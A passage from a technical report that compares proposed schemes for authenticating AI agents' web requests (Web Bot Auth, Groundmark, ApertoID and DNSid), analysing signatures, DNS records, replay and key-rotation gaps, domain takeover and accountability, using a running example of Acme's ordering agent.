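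Meta appears to have started signing some requests around 12 October 2026, without announcing it. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Jérôme Segura of DataDome noticed signatures on requests from the Muse agent and from Meta-WebIndexer, a crawler that gathers pages for AI search. Segura called the number of signed requests "relatively small" and gave no percentage. At the end of October, Meta's public instructions still described only a check based on IP addresses.

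Cloudflare checks signatures across its network and has accepted them in its programme for verified bots since July 2025. Edge, a smaller network, sells a filter that fetches key directories and checks signatures. DataDome, a bot-detection company, validates Meta's signatures for its customers, and HUMAN Security, another bot-detection company, has built tools that use the signatures of ChatGPT's agent.

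There seems to be no public measurement of the share of agent requests that are signed, but DataDome's traffic figures give an idea of what it could be. The company counted nearly 25 billion requests from AI companies' crawlers and agents in the third quarter of 2026. Agents that operate a browser, such as Muse and ChatGPT's, made 58.2 million requests in September, roughly 0.7% of the quarter's monthly average. Even if these agents signed every request, more than 99% of the AI traffic that DataDome sees could still be unsigned. Two of Meta's crawlers, including Meta-WebIndexer, accounted for almost half of the total, so Meta's decision about signing Meta-WebIndexer's requests will affect the share far more than its decision about Muse.

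Browser agents matter more than crawlers to a supplier worried about orders, and few companies run the popular ones. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reports that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests HUMAN Security observed in one month. Most of those requests went to product and search pages, not to checkout. If these two companies signed all their requests, websites could verify most of this traffic.

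### Unsigned visitors and gatekeepers

As more agents sign their requests, websites may stop admitting those that don't. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and businesses, recommends checking the operator's signature on every consequential request: "No signature, no entry." But it also notes that an agent working inside a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. A website that applied the rule only to visitors it recognised as software would turn away an honest agent that gave its name without a signature, but admit one that pretended to be a person. The briefing therefore also recommends limits on the action itself, such as spending caps and a fresh confirmation from the customer.

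Crawlbase, which sells web-scraping services, expects signed agents to skip most checks while everyone else faces the same obstacles as before. The company has a stake in this, since its customers collect pages that websites may not want to give them. But Google's anti-abuse staff described a similar situation before signatures were common. Their *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), slides for the IETF, calls agents "guilty by association" because websites link automation with abuse, and concludes that agents will need special treatment to succeed.

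Rijo's *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (2026) reports that 65.3% of 21,491 popular websites let through all ten kinds of automated test visitor that DataDome sent. Some of the shops where people most want to use agents do stop them, though. ClawBeat's *The next hurdle for AI agents* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch article, reports that Amazon has blocked Muse from its shop, and that tests meant to confirm a visitor is human have stopped agents even at Walmart, one of Meta's partners. A signature could solve the problem at Walmart, which wants to admit Muse and needs a way to recognise it. Amazon would still want to block Muse, and a signature would make that easier.

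The other concern is who decides which signatures count. Cloudflare routes over 16% of global internet traffic and began blocking AI crawlers by default in July 2025, according to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026). In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Agent Community approves of the signatures but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. To get onto Cloudflare's list of verified bots or signed agents, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum traffic volume. If the traffic stops for a while, Cloudflare removes the agent. Acme's agent, which places a few orders a week, might never qualify, even though its signatures are as valid as Google's.

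Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* answers that Web Bot Auth is an open standard that anyone can implement, and that Cloudflare is "one option, not the whole stack". This is true of the protocol, since Acme needs nobody's approval to publish a key and the supplier can check Acme's signature on its own server. But a small business that pays Cloudflare to keep bots away will probably accept Cloudflare's default settings, and then whether Acme gets in depends on Cloudflare's list.

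Meunier and Major write that a website can't learn anything about a sender from a missing signature, since the sender may be a person, a harmless program or an attacker. The draft doesn't require websites to treat unsigned requests differently and, in their view, gives them no grounds to do so. The reasoning is sound, but each site still decides how to treat unsigned requests. Sites could come to require signatures, just as Gmail and Outlook.com made DMARC records compulsory for bulk email senders without any change to the standard.

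The working group's charter requires it to address effects on the openness of the web and to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", according to the IETF announcement. The group has moved slowly. It was due to submit a finished standard for approval in April 2026 but didn't adopt its first draft until September. At the Montréal meeting, several experienced participants, including Eric Rescorla and Martin Thomson, asked the group to define the problem and the use cases before working on the documents.

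Rescorla has since proposed an alternative with Richard Barnes of Cisco. Their *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026) describes a system that would let a website separate wanted from unwanted traffic and limit the number of requests, without linking any request to a particular sender. The working group gave 40 minutes each to this draft and to Meunier and Major's at its July 2026 meeting. Anonymous authentication would suit an individual who doesn't want every shop to know that their agent is comparing prices, but it wouldn't help the supplier find out who ordered three thousand units of X-42.

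## Groundmark and ApertoID: agent keys in DNS records

To check a Web Bot Auth signature, the supplier fetches a key file from Acme's web server. Groundmark and ApertoID put the key in a DNS TXT record instead, as DKIM does, so Acme only needs to control its domain's DNS to publish a key.

Neither scheme has official standing. The two Groundmark drafts expired on 25 November 2026, apparently without a replacement. *ApertoID* (Ferro, 2026) is in its third version and expires on 11 February 2027. The IETF held a special session in July on how agents could find each other, but it had not led to a working group by September, according to Domain Brief's *Ein halbes Dutzend Vorschläge will KI-Agenten ins Adressbuch des Internets schreiben*.

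### The sample order in Groundmark

In Noss and Jeftovic's example, Acme's agent orders three units of X-42 through the supplier's web interface. With the times moved to the morning of 30 November 2026 and the long values shortened, the request looks like this:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
Host: api.supplier.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:X48E9q...:
Signature-Input: gm=("@method" "@authority" "@target-uri"
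  "content-digest"); created=1796030100; expires=1796030400;
  keyid="purchasing.acmecorp.example"; alg="ed25519"
Signature: gm=:9R...:

{"sku":"X-42","quantity":3}
```

The headers follow RFC 9421, the standard behind Web Bot Auth, but Groundmark gives the agent fewer choices about what to sign. The agent must sign the request type, the website's name and the full web address. If the request has a body, the agent must also sign the Content-Digest header, which Web Bot Auth leaves optional. An intruder who copied these headers from a log could not use them to place a different order.

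The keyid is the agent's domain name, so the supplier's software knows where to find the key. It makes seven checks:

1. It confirms that the signature covers all the required parts and includes the required settings.
2. It checks that the signing time is within 300 seconds of its own clock and that the signature has not expired.
3. It fetches the TXT record at _agentid.purchasing.acmecorp.example through a resolver that validates DNSSEC. If validation fails or there is no usable record, it rejects the order.
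4. It hashes the body as it arrived and compares the result with the Content-Digest header.
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request.
6. It verifies the signature with the public key from the TXT record.
7. If the supplier wants more than proof of control over the domain, it fetches and evaluates third-party attestations.

### Five-minute limits, nonces and new keys

The supplier accepts an order signed at 9:15 until 9:20. If an intruder sends a copy at 9:18, the copy passes all seven checks and the supplier ships three more units. Noss and Jeftovic recommend that suppliers require a nonce for higher-risk transactions and reject any nonce they have already seen. But the sample order has no nonce and the seven checks don't mention one, so if a programmer implemented only those checks, the supplier would still accept the copy.

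The draft is also vague about how long the supplier must keep a nonce. Suppose the agent's clock is four minutes fast. An order that arrives at 9:15 then has a signing time of 9:19 and stays valid until 9:24. A supplier that deletes nonces after five minutes would accept a copy of the order at 9:21. ApertoID avoids this by having the supplier keep each nonce until five minutes after the signing time in the request.

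A nonce doesn't prevent accidental duplicate orders. If the connection drops before the supplier confirms an order, the agent may sign it again with a new nonce. An order number in the body would let the supplier recognise the repeat.

To replace its key, Acme follows these steps:

1. It adds a label, such as kid=k1, to the existing record and waits at least one TTL, which should be no more than five minutes.
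2. It creates a new key pair and publishes the public key in a second record, labelled k2.
3. The agent starts signing with the new key and writes its keyid as purchasing.acmecorp.example#k2.
4. After at least two TTLs, Acme removes the old record.

The first step is easy to forget, but if there are two records and one has no label, suppliers must treat the agent's identity as invalid, and every order fails. The draft should also include a wait between steps 2 and 3, but it doesn't. A resolver that stored the old record a minute earlier won't return k2 for another four minutes, and until then the supplier will reject orders signed with the new key.

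### Attestations and anonymous operators

The first six checks show only that the sender could use the key published for Acme's domain. Acme can publish a second kind of record that points to a statement about the operator:

```
_agentclaim.purchasing.acmecorp.example. 300 IN TXT
  "v=gm1; exp=2026-12-01; ref=https://verify.example.net/a/4f9f...;
   idsp=verify.example.net; claim=operator-verified"
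```

Here verify.example.net is an identity service provider, a third party that checks facts about operators and signs the results. The supplier downloads the signed statement from the address in ref= and verifies it with the provider's own key, which is also in DNS. Noss and Jeftovic (2026), in *Groundmark Attestation Framework and Identity Service Provider Profile*, define four levels:

| Level | What the provider has checked | What the supplier can conclude |
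|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The sender controls the agent's domain |
| 1 | The operator exists, controls the domain and has accepted the provider's terms | An identifiable party is accountable for the agent |
| 2 | One specific fact, such as a professional licence | A third party verified that fact by the methods it discloses |
| 3 | A fact, to a named legal standard such as Canada's anti-money-laundering rules | The supplier may rely on it for its own legal duties, if the regulator recognises the provider |

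Acme's attestation is at Level 1. The provider states that it found the company in the Ontario Business Registry and confirmed the company's control of the domain by emailing postmaster@acmecorp.example. Providers must disclose their methods so that suppliers can decide how much to trust the result. But a provider could lie about its methods, and no cryptographic check would reveal the lie. Anyone can become a provider, so a fraudster could deceive a supplier by vouching for themselves unless the supplier accepts only providers it already trusts.

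A Level 1 attestation doesn't have to name the operator. It may include a display name, but the operator chooses that name and the provider doesn't have to check it. A fraudster with a registered company and the domain acme-corp.example could get a genuine attestation that displays "Acme Corp". For this reason, the draft forbids suppliers from basing trust on the display name. Neither Groundmark draft includes a procedure for getting the operator's legal name from the provider, so a supplier with an unpaid invoice would depend on the provider's terms or a court order.

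This anonymity is deliberate. Noss and Jeftovic expect most transactions to happen at Level 0, because they think a recipient should ask for no more identification than the risk justifies. An agent that only looks up the price of X-42 has little reason to identify its owner. Noss and Jeftovic also advise individuals to publish their agents' keys under a hosting provider's domain, which keeps their personal domains out of the public record. The supplier then finds the hosting provider's name, as it does with many rented agents under Web Bot Auth. A supplier that ships goods on credit can refuse anonymous orders by requiring Level 1 or higher.

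Providers can also revoke attestations, and the supplier is supposed to check whether one has been revoked at an address the provider runs. If that address doesn't respond, the supplier must decline the transaction at Level 3 and usually at Level 2. At Level 1 it may go ahead if it logs the decision and keeps the log for a year. Anyone who can block the connection could therefore keep a revoked Level 1 attestation in use until it expires.

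### ApertoID's policy and agent records

Groundmark gives Acme no way to announce that its agents always sign. ApertoID adds this with a policy record for the whole domain, modelled on DMARC, and a separate record for each agent:

```
_apertoid.acmecorp.example. 3600 IN TXT
  "v=APERTOID1; p=reject; rua=mailto:security@acmecorp.example"

purchasing._apertoid.acmecorp.example. 3600 IN TXT
  "v=APERTOID1; url=https://purchasing.acmecorp.example/agent;
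   k=ed25519; pk=2TmyMj...; type=ai; exp=1798761600"
```

The operator uses the p= value to ask recipients to reject requests that fail verification, flag them ("warn") or take no action ("none"). In the agent's record, pk= contains the public key and exp= its expiry date, here 1 January 2027.

Ferro requires every published key to have an expiry date and recommends one no more than 90 days ahead. A Groundmark key works until somebody deletes the record, so if Acme switched off an agent and forgot about it, the agent's key could remain usable for years. Under ApertoID the same key would stop working within months, even if nobody at Acme noticed that a thief had copied it. But Acme's orders fail if it forgets to renew the record. The verification steps also have a gap, because they accept a record that has pk= but neither k= nor exp=, and a key in such a record never expires.

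Acme can revoke an agent by replacing its record with one that contains "status=revoked". Ferro recommends a TTL of one hour for the original record and five minutes for the replacement. Resolvers that have stored the original can keep using it until its TTL expires.

If Acme rents its agent from a platform, its record can refer to one that the platform publishes:

```
purchasing._apertoid.acmecorp.example. 3600 IN TXT
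  "v=APERTOID1; include=client42._apertoid.platform.example"
```

The supplier then learns that Acme has authorised this agent, even though the platform holds the key. Under Web Bot Auth, the supplier might have learned only the platform's name.

ApertoID also allows records without a key, which list only the agent's web address. The supplier is supposed to compare this address with the one the request came from, but neither an ordinary web request nor ApertoID's signature header includes the sender's web address. Ferro warns against treating a match as proof of who sent the request, and a careful supplier should ignore records without keys.

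In *ApertoID-Signature* (Ferro, 2026), the agent signs its domain, its label, the time, a nonce, the request type, the path and a hash of the body. The nonce is compulsory, which is an improvement on Groundmark. But the agent doesn't sign the name of the website it contacts. If two suppliers both take orders at the path /orders, the first could forward Acme's order to the second within five minutes, and the second would accept it because it had never seen that nonce. Ferro relies on TLS to keep outsiders from obtaining the signature, but TLS doesn't help when the recipient is dishonest or its logs leak. Groundmark prevents this kind of forwarding because its signature covers the website's name.

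### What a policy against unlisted agents reveals

Suppose Acme publishes p=reject and the supplier receives an order from an agent that claims to act for Acme. The order has an ApertoID signature under the label "sales", but when the supplier looks up sales._apertoid.acmecorp.example, it finds no record. The supplier learns that Acme doesn't list this agent and wants recipients to refuse it. It still can't tell whether the sender is a fraudster or a new Acme agent whose record Acme forgot to publish.

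If the order is unsigned and somebody has typed "Acme" into the order form, the supplier has no label to look up, though it can still find Acme's policy if it knows Acme's domain. Ferro's verification steps permit the supplier to reject the order in this case, and the draft's security advice recommends doing so. But an Acme employee using a browser would send the same kind of unsigned form. DMARC works because every email has a From line and the policy covers all mail from the domain. Web requests have no such line, and an ApertoID policy covers only agents, so the supplier has to work out whether an agent sent the order before applying the policy.

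If an agent never mentions Acme, the supplier has no domain to look up. The policy therefore makes Acme's name harder to misuse, but it can't expose rogue agents in general.

The policy could still matter in a dispute. If the supplier shipped goods on an unsigned order, Acme could argue that its DNS records had warned against this. However, Acme could also remove an agent's record after an expensive mistake and claim that it had never listed the agent. DNS keeps no history, so the supplier would need its own copy of the record. (DNSid, by contrast, keeps its keys outside DNS, with a log of past changes.)

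### Hijacked domains and abandoned subdomains

Under both schemes, whoever controls a domain's DNS counts as its rightful owner. An intruder who gets into Acme's registrar account can point the domain to new name servers, publish a new agent key and sign any order in Acme's name. Under ApertoID, the intruder could also list new agents or change the policy to "none".

Groundmark's attestations offer limited protection here. The signed statement names Acme's domain but not the agent's key, so it remains valid when the key changes. If the intruder leaves the _agentclaim record in place, the supplier will see a verified operator until the attestation expires or the provider revokes it.

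The same can happen without a break-in if Acme lets its domain lapse and a stranger registers it. In ApertoID, an operator changing keys can sign the new key with the old one as a safeguard. Ferro acknowledges that this doesn't help against a new domain owner, who can leave that signature out.

An attacker can take control of a subdomain even while the main domain is secure. In February 2024, the security company Guardio reported that this had happened to marthastewart.msn.com, a disused subdomain of Microsoft's MSN. MSN's DNS still had an alias pointing that name to msnmarthastewartsweeps.com, a domain that had lapsed. In 2022 somebody registered the lapsed domain and gained control of the records that the alias returned, including the SPF record. They added their own servers to the SPF record, so their spam passed the SPF check as mail from an MSN address.

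Under Web Bot Auth, the same spammer could have signed an agent's requests as marthastewart.msn.com with only a web server for that name, a TLS certificate and a key file. Groundmark would have been harder to abuse, because an alias applies to one exact name. A lookup of _agentid.marthastewart.msn.com would still have gone to MSN's name servers, where the spammer couldn't publish anything. An intruder would need control of the subdomain's name servers to add a Groundmark record.

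ApertoID's include= tag has much the same weakness as the MSN alias. If the platform named in Acme's record goes out of business and its domain lapses, the next owner can publish a key there and sign orders as Acme's agent.

DNSSEC would not stop any of these takeovers. MSN's alias was a genuine record, so a DNSSEC signature on it would have been valid, and a domain's new owner can set up DNSSEC too. DNSSEC does stop forged answers, such as a false key planted in a resolver's cache. It also lets a resolver detect a false claim that Acme has no policy record, because DNSSEC can prove that a name doesn't exist. The supplier should validate the signatures on its own machines or use a resolver it trusts, since a malicious resolver could report that a forged record had passed.

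### How many domains use DNSSEC

Few domains could use Groundmark today. APNIC Blog's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) puts DNSSEC validation in 2025 at 36% (roughly the share of users' lookups that go through a resolver that checks signatures) and signing at 7% (the share of domains that have signatures). Whisper Security gives a lower signing rate, 4.7% of 209 million domains under generic endings such as .com.

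DNSSEC use varies by sector. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* reports an August 2026 test of 905 domains in twelve sectors. It found that 33.8% of government domains outside the US mandate, 25.3% of financial companies and 2.9% of sports brands used DNSSEC. The samples were small and the author used his own tool, but the differences are large enough to suggest that some sectors are much better prepared.

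DNSSEC is easier for the supplier, which can switch to a validating resolver. Acme has to sign its domain and send a fingerprint of its DNSSEC key to the registry, usually through its registrar. If it makes a mistake, validating resolvers reject every answer for the domain, and Acme's website and email can go down along with the agent. Acme could limit the damage by registering a separate domain for its agents, but suppliers would then have to learn that this domain also belongs to Acme.

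Several national registries, including those for .ch and .se, now update the fingerprint automatically. The .com registry, which has 42% of all domains, can't do this until it gets approval from ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system. The IETF has published guidelines meant to help with that approval.

Even a supplier that has set everything up correctly can be affected by changes elsewhere in DNS. On 11 October 2026, the DNS root switched to a new signing key, which resolvers need as their trust anchor. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that the change went as planned but affected some systems. A resolver that trusted only the old key would fail to validate Acme's record, and Groundmark would require the supplier to reject the order. ApertoID only recommends DNSSEC, which lets many more domains use it now. But without DNSSEC, an attacker who can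 forge DNS answers can also forge Acme's key.

### Key sizes and DNS answers

DNS answers usually travel over UDP, and operators try to keep them within 1,232 bytes because networks may split larger ones and lose some of the fragments. An Ed25519 public key takes 32 bytes, or 43 characters as text in a TXT record, so it fits easily.

Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents*, estimated in June how much information about an agent would fit in one answer. They had few real agents to measure, so they used 119,757 web addresses of existing online services and the source code of 62,739 servers that offer tools to AI models. They took values near the upper end of each distribution and added them up:

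```
web address of the agent                108 bytes
names of its capabilities               494
communication protocol                    7
DNSSEC signature (RSA, 2,048 bits)      296
hash of the agent's certificate          35
other parts of the DNS message           86
total                                 1,026 bytes
```

The total is 83% of the limit, and most agents would need less. But the 1% of servers with the longest capability lists had at least 1,918 characters of names, which wouldn't fit. The researchers work at Verisign, which has proposed its own DNS record types for agents, so the company has an interest in the result.

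The estimate also assumes today's signature algorithms. ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the post-quantum algorithm ML-DSA, produces 2,420-byte signatures. Replacing the RSA signature in the estimate with an ML-DSA-44 signature would raise the total to about 3,200 bytes.

Agent keys have the same problem. An ML-DSA-44 public key is 1,312 bytes, which exceeds the limit on its own, and it takes about 1,750 characters when written as text. With an ML-DSA-44 signature from DNSSEC, the answer to a Groundmark lookup would be roughly 4,300 bytes. While Acme was changing keys, the answer would contain both the old and new keys and exceed 6,000 bytes.

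Larger answers can still get through if the server signals the resolver to retry over TCP, which sets up a connection first and can carry longer messages. Retrying takes more time, and Seethiraju and colleagues cite failure rates of about 0.1% to 0.3% for oversized answers. It might be better to put only a 32-byte hash of the key in DNS and have the agent send the full key with its request. The supplier could then hash the key and compare the result with the hash in DNS, much as AIRP's k= tag works. Groundmark would need a new version to allow this, because its p= field must contain the key itself.

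### Replacing a weak algorithm

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They report that each company, while testing unreleased AI models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They don't name the algorithms. According to the companies, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. Both have brought forward their switch to those standards, to the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and that it concerns algorithms now in use, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026). The findings do not break 2,048-bit RSA, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomingbit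 summarises in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048...* (2026).

Because the companies named no algorithms, Acme can't tell whether the weaknesses affect Ed25519, which both agent schemes depend on. If somebody found a practical way to compute Ed25519 private keys from public ones, they could take Acme's public key from DNS and sign orders as Acme. Acme would then need a different algorithm, since shorter key lifetimes would help little when each new key is public too.

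People often plan this kind of change around quantum computers. According to APNIC Blog's *Rolling the root key*, information that must stay secret for 20 years may need post-quantum protection now, while quantum computers are less of a concern for secrets that last five years or less. But AI could find a weakness in the mathematics sooner than quantum computers become a threat, and with less warning, so short-lived keys also need a replacement ready.

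Groundmark is better prepared for a change of algorithm because the k= field in each record specifies the algorithm, and later documents can add new ones. Acme could publish an Ed25519 key and an ML-DSA key side by side during the change, although ML-DSA has no standard k= value yet and few suppliers would have software that accepted it.

ApertoID also has a k= field, but the rest of the design assumes Ed25519. The format allows exactly 43 characters for a key and 86 for a signature. Ferro rejects support for multiple algorithms because an attacker might trick the two sides into using the weakest one. That danger is real when the sender and recipient negotiate an algorithm for each request, but it is much smaller in Groundmark, where the operator fixes the algorithm in a DNSSEC-signed record and the supplier must reject a signature that uses any other.

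But changing the agent's key would not be enough, because the supplier also relies on every DNSSEC signature between the root and Acme's record. An attacker who could forge one of those signatures could replace Acme's ML-DSA key with their own. In Whisper Security's count, 57.9% of signed domains use RSA with SHA-256, 39.4% use the elliptic-curve algorithm ECDSA P-256, and 1.5% use Ed25519. None of these algorithms is post-quantum. Acme can't change the algorithms used by the root or its top-level domain, and such changes are slow. The root's new key, which uses the same algorithm as the old one, first appeared in DNS in January 2025, 21 months before it came into use.

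## DNSid: finding who was responsible for an agent at a past date

Suppose a bank lends Acme money against the goods in its warehouse. On 12 March 2027, Acme's agent sends the bank a signed stock report. Acme replaces the agent's key on 3 May, switches the agent off on 30 June and sells the domain acmecorp.example to another company, Birch, on 15 July. In October an auditor discovers that the report listed three thousand units of X-42 that never existed, and asks who was responsible for the agent that signed it.

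DNS and web servers hold only current data. When the auditor looks up purchasing.acmecorp.example in October, the reply comes from Birch. If Birch has no agent there, the auditor finds no key. If Birch runs its own purchasing agent under that name, the auditor finds Birch's key, and the genuine March report fails the check as a forgery would. Birch could also write a false report, date it 12 March and sign it with its own key, and that report would pass. Even without the sale, the auditor couldn't verify the March report, because Acme's key file would contain only the key from May.

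Ihsanullah designed DNSid to identify who was responsible for an agent at a past date. Its DNS record points to the agent's keys and to a log that preserves earlier keys. CircleID's *Known Expands Advisory Council to Advance DNS-Based AI Agent Identity* reports that DNSid was still an individual draft on 2 December 2026.

### The DNSid record

In DNSid, Acme would publish a record like this for its agent:

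```
_dnsid.purchasing.acmecorp.example. 300 IN TXT
  "v=DNSid1; gi=acmecorp.example;
   ek=https://acmecorp.example/dnsid/entity-keys.json;
   ku=https://purchasing.acmecorp.example/dnsid/op-keys.json;
   lr=scitt:https://log.example.net/entries/3f9a;
   su=https://acmecorp.example/dnsid/status;
   sg=..."
```

All six tags after the version are compulsory:

| Tag | Content |
|---|---|
| gi | The domain of the accountable entity, here Acme |
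| ek | The web address of Acme's own public key |
| ku | The web address of the agent's public key |
| lr | The type of log and the location of the agent's entry in it |
| su | The web address of the agent's current status, such as active, retired or revoked |
| sg | Acme's signature over all the other tags |

To check sg=, a verifier fetches Acme's key from the address in ek=, puts the other tags in alphabetical order and verifies the signature over them. This shows that nobody has altered the record since Acme signed it. However, an attacker who can forge DNS answers could replace the record with one that names the attacker's domain and key, and the signature on that record would also verify. DNSSEC would prevent this, but the draft only recommends it. To rely on the link between the agent and Acme, a verifier must therefore also check the log.

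A supplier dealing with a live agent must also look up the agent's status. If the status server doesn't respond, the supplier's software must report the identity as indeterminate and must not treat the agent as active.

### The company's key and the agent's key

Acme uses one key pair for the company and another for the agent. The company's key signs the DNS record and most log entries. The agent's key signs messages and reports. Verifiers must reject the record if the two public keys are the same.

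Using separate keys limits what a thief can do with one of them. The agent's key is easier to steal because it has to be available whenever the agent works. A thief who has it can sign false reports but can't change the DNS record's signed contents, and Acme can use the company key to revoke the agent's identity. A thief with only the company key can't sign reports as the agent, but could sign a false record or permanently revoke the identities of all Acme's agents, because that key also authorises revocations.

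### The log

The log begins with an issuance event, which contains the agent's name, Acme's domain, the date and the public keys of both Acme and the agent. The event is signed with both corresponding private keys. Ihsanullah describes the agent's signature as its consent to the arrangement, but in practice whoever controls the agent's key gives that consent. The second signature therefore adds little when Acme controls both keys. Requiring both signatures is more useful when a contractor runs the agent under its own domain and names Acme in gi=, because the contractor can't make Acme accountable without Acme's signature. It also stops Acme from claiming the contractor's agent without a signature from the agent's key.

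For Acme's agent, the log would look like this by October:

```
4 January  ISSUANCE      purchasing.acmecorp.example
                         gi=acmecorp.example
                         agent key A, company key C   signed by C and A
3 May      KEY_ROTATION  agent key A -> agent key B   signed by A
30 June    RETIREMENT                                 signed by C
```

The log must be append-only, and its operator must be able to prove that it contains a given entry. One common design is a Merkle tree. The operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one value remains. This value, the root, depends on every entry. To prove that one entry is among a million, the operator supplies only about 20 hashes. If the operator later changed an old entry, the root would change too, and anyone who had saved the earlier root could detect the change.

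The draft has no complete procedure for checking an old report, but the auditor could use the log as follows:

1. The auditor obtains the agent's entries and checks the proofs that the log contains them.
2. The auditor verifies both signatures on the issuance event with the keys recorded in it.
3. The auditor follows the key changes and finds that key A was in force from 4 January to 3 May.
4. The auditor verifies the report with key A.
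5. The auditor looks for a revocation, and finds only the retirement.

Retirement means that Acme switched the agent off as planned, and it isn't a reason to doubt the agent's earlier work. The auditor can conclude that the report came from an agent that the holder of acmecorp.example had accepted responsibility for.

Revocation is harder to interpret. Suppose Acme had discovered on 3 May that a thief had key A, and had revoked the agent's identity with the reason "keyCompromise". Under AIRP, Flores's scheme for model providers, declaring a key compromised voids everything it ever signed. Under DNSid, verifiers should distrust work from the period of suspected compromise, but earlier work may keep its value. However, the revocation event has no field for when the compromise began. The auditor would have to use other evidence to determine whether the thief already had the key on 12 March,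 and Acme would have a reason to give an early date.

A thief could also log a change from key A to their own key, because a change requires only key A's signature. Acme could again respond with revocation, but it would then have to register the agent again, with no link to its earlier history.

Even an honest key change can briefly interrupt verification. In the draft's procedure, the agent publishes its new key before it logs the change. A supplier that checks in between finds a key with no connection to the issuance event and must treat the link to Acme as unverified.

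### Gaps in the auditor's evidence

The auditor first has to find the log. Under the draft, verifiers use the address in lr=, but Birch has controlled that DNS record since July. The bank therefore needed to save the log reference when it received the report. The draft contains no instruction for Acme to include the reference in the report or for the bank to keep it.

The issuance event is also weak historical evidence because it contains the keys used to check it. Anybody could create two key pairs and sign an event that links purchasing.acmecorp.example to acmecorp.example. In March the bank could have detected a fake by comparing the event's keys with the files on Acme's web servers. By October those files are gone, and the auditor can confirm only that the event is internally consistent. A log could prevent this by checking that the applicant controls the domain before accepting an issuance,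 much as certificate authorities do, but the draft leaves such checks to local policy.

The log dates only the keys, and the signer writes the report's date. Someone who copied key A in June could therefore sign a report and date it 12 March. The auditor could rule this out if the log also held a hash of each report or if an independent service had timestamped it. Ihsanullah leaves the rules for signed work products to later documents. In this case, the bank's mail server probably recorded when the report arrived.

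The draft also doesn't define a log in enough detail for anyone to build one. It lists the events and says who must sign them, but doesn't specify how to encode them, which bytes to sign or what form the proofs take. Each type of log is supposed to have its own specification, listed in a registry that starts out empty. Until somebody writes one, two companies that both follow DNSid may be unable to read each other's logs. The accountable entity also chooses the log, which can be private. If Acme ran its own log and nobody else kept copies of the root, Acme could rewrite the log's history before showing it to the auditor.

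DNSid also has no event for recording a transfer of responsibility. Suppose Acme had sold its whole purchasing business in July and Birch had kept the agent running. The log could not record that Acme answers for the agent's work up to 15 July and Birch for the work after that. Acme would have to retire the old identity, and Birch would have to start a new one without the old one's history. TechIntelPro's *Identity Digital Launches DNSid Identity Standard for AI Agents* describes DNSid as keeping an authoritative record of transfers, but the June draft reserves transfers for future work.

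The most serious omission for a company with many agents may be that DNSid gives it no way to replace its own key without breaking its verified links to them. The bank's software is supposed to compare the company key recorded at issuance with the one Acme publishes now. If Acme changed its key, the comparison would fail for every agent it had registered, and their links to Acme would count as unverified. Acme might need to change its key soon to adopt a quantum-resistant algorithm. Losing the key would be worse, because the log accepts a revocation only if it is signed with the company key recorded at issuance. Acme could still change the agent's status on its website, but it could never log the revocation.

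### From the domain to its registrant

Even if every check succeeds, the auditor gets only a domain name, acmecorp.example. The issuance event doesn't include the company's name, and gi= must be a domain. Ihsanullah assumes that accountability ends at the registrant, the person or organisation that registered the domain, because they can be reached through the registration system.

In October, however, the registrant is Birch, so a lookup of the registration data gives Birch's details or none, and the auditor has to ask the registrar who held the domain in March. DNSid preserves the history of the keys but relies on others for the history of the domain's ownership. The bank knows from the loan contract that it was dealing with Acme, but a stranger who received the report would have no such contract.

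Registration data is also often hidden. In 2018, ICANN responded to European privacy law by letting registrars withhold registrants' contact details from public lookups. Interisle Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that these lookups did not identify about 86% of registrants, up from about 24% before the change. The higher figure includes domains registered through privacy services, which replace the customer's details with their own. Namefi's *Can an AI Agent Own a Domain?* notes that most registrars now mask registrants' details by default. Namefi, which sells domains to agents' owners, holds the account holder who deployed the agent responsible for such a domain.

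The hidden details may also be wrong. In 2010, the research institute NORC reported to ICANN that only 23% of the registration records it sampled were fully accurate by strict criteria, though about twice as many met slightly looser ones. ICANN has since required registrars to confirm that a customer's email address or telephone number works. That makes the registrant easier to contact, but a fraudster with a working email address can still give a false name. An investigator might then have to rely on payment records, which wouldn't identify the fraudster if the card was stolen.

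An agent can work under an opaque name such as agent-7f3a9c2b.example, and identifying its registrant may take legal process, which Ihsanullah presents as a privacy feature. An agent's name can reveal a lot about the person it works for. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) raises this question. A person whose agent books medical appointments has good reason not to publish their name. But a supplier owed a few hundred dollars is unlikely to go to court just to learn whom to bill.

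The draft isn't entirely consistent about cheap domain names. It allows an agent's own domain to be cheap because accountability rests on the domain in gi=. But it also recommends that each agent have its own registered domain, and the same domain can serve as the gi= domain. Accountability may then rest on a name that somebody bought for a few dollars under a false identity.

Ihsanullah replies that a new name has a short history, and verifiers can treat an identity with no past differently from one with years of logged activity. This is a reasonable defence against someone who registers a domain in the morning and orders goods on credit in the afternoon. But it puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage and is weak against patient fraudsters, who could register a hundred agents today, leave them idle for two years and then use them. The log would show two years without a revocation, but no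 evidence of honest trading.

A fraudster could also buy an established identity. If Acme sold Birch the agent's private key and the company key along with the domain, Birch could continue the same log, and nothing in it would show the change of owner. A verifier that trusted the name because of its long history would be trusting the wrong company. Ihsanullah writes that a replacement identity can't import the trust of the old one, which is true if the replacement has new keys, but Birch would be using the old ones.

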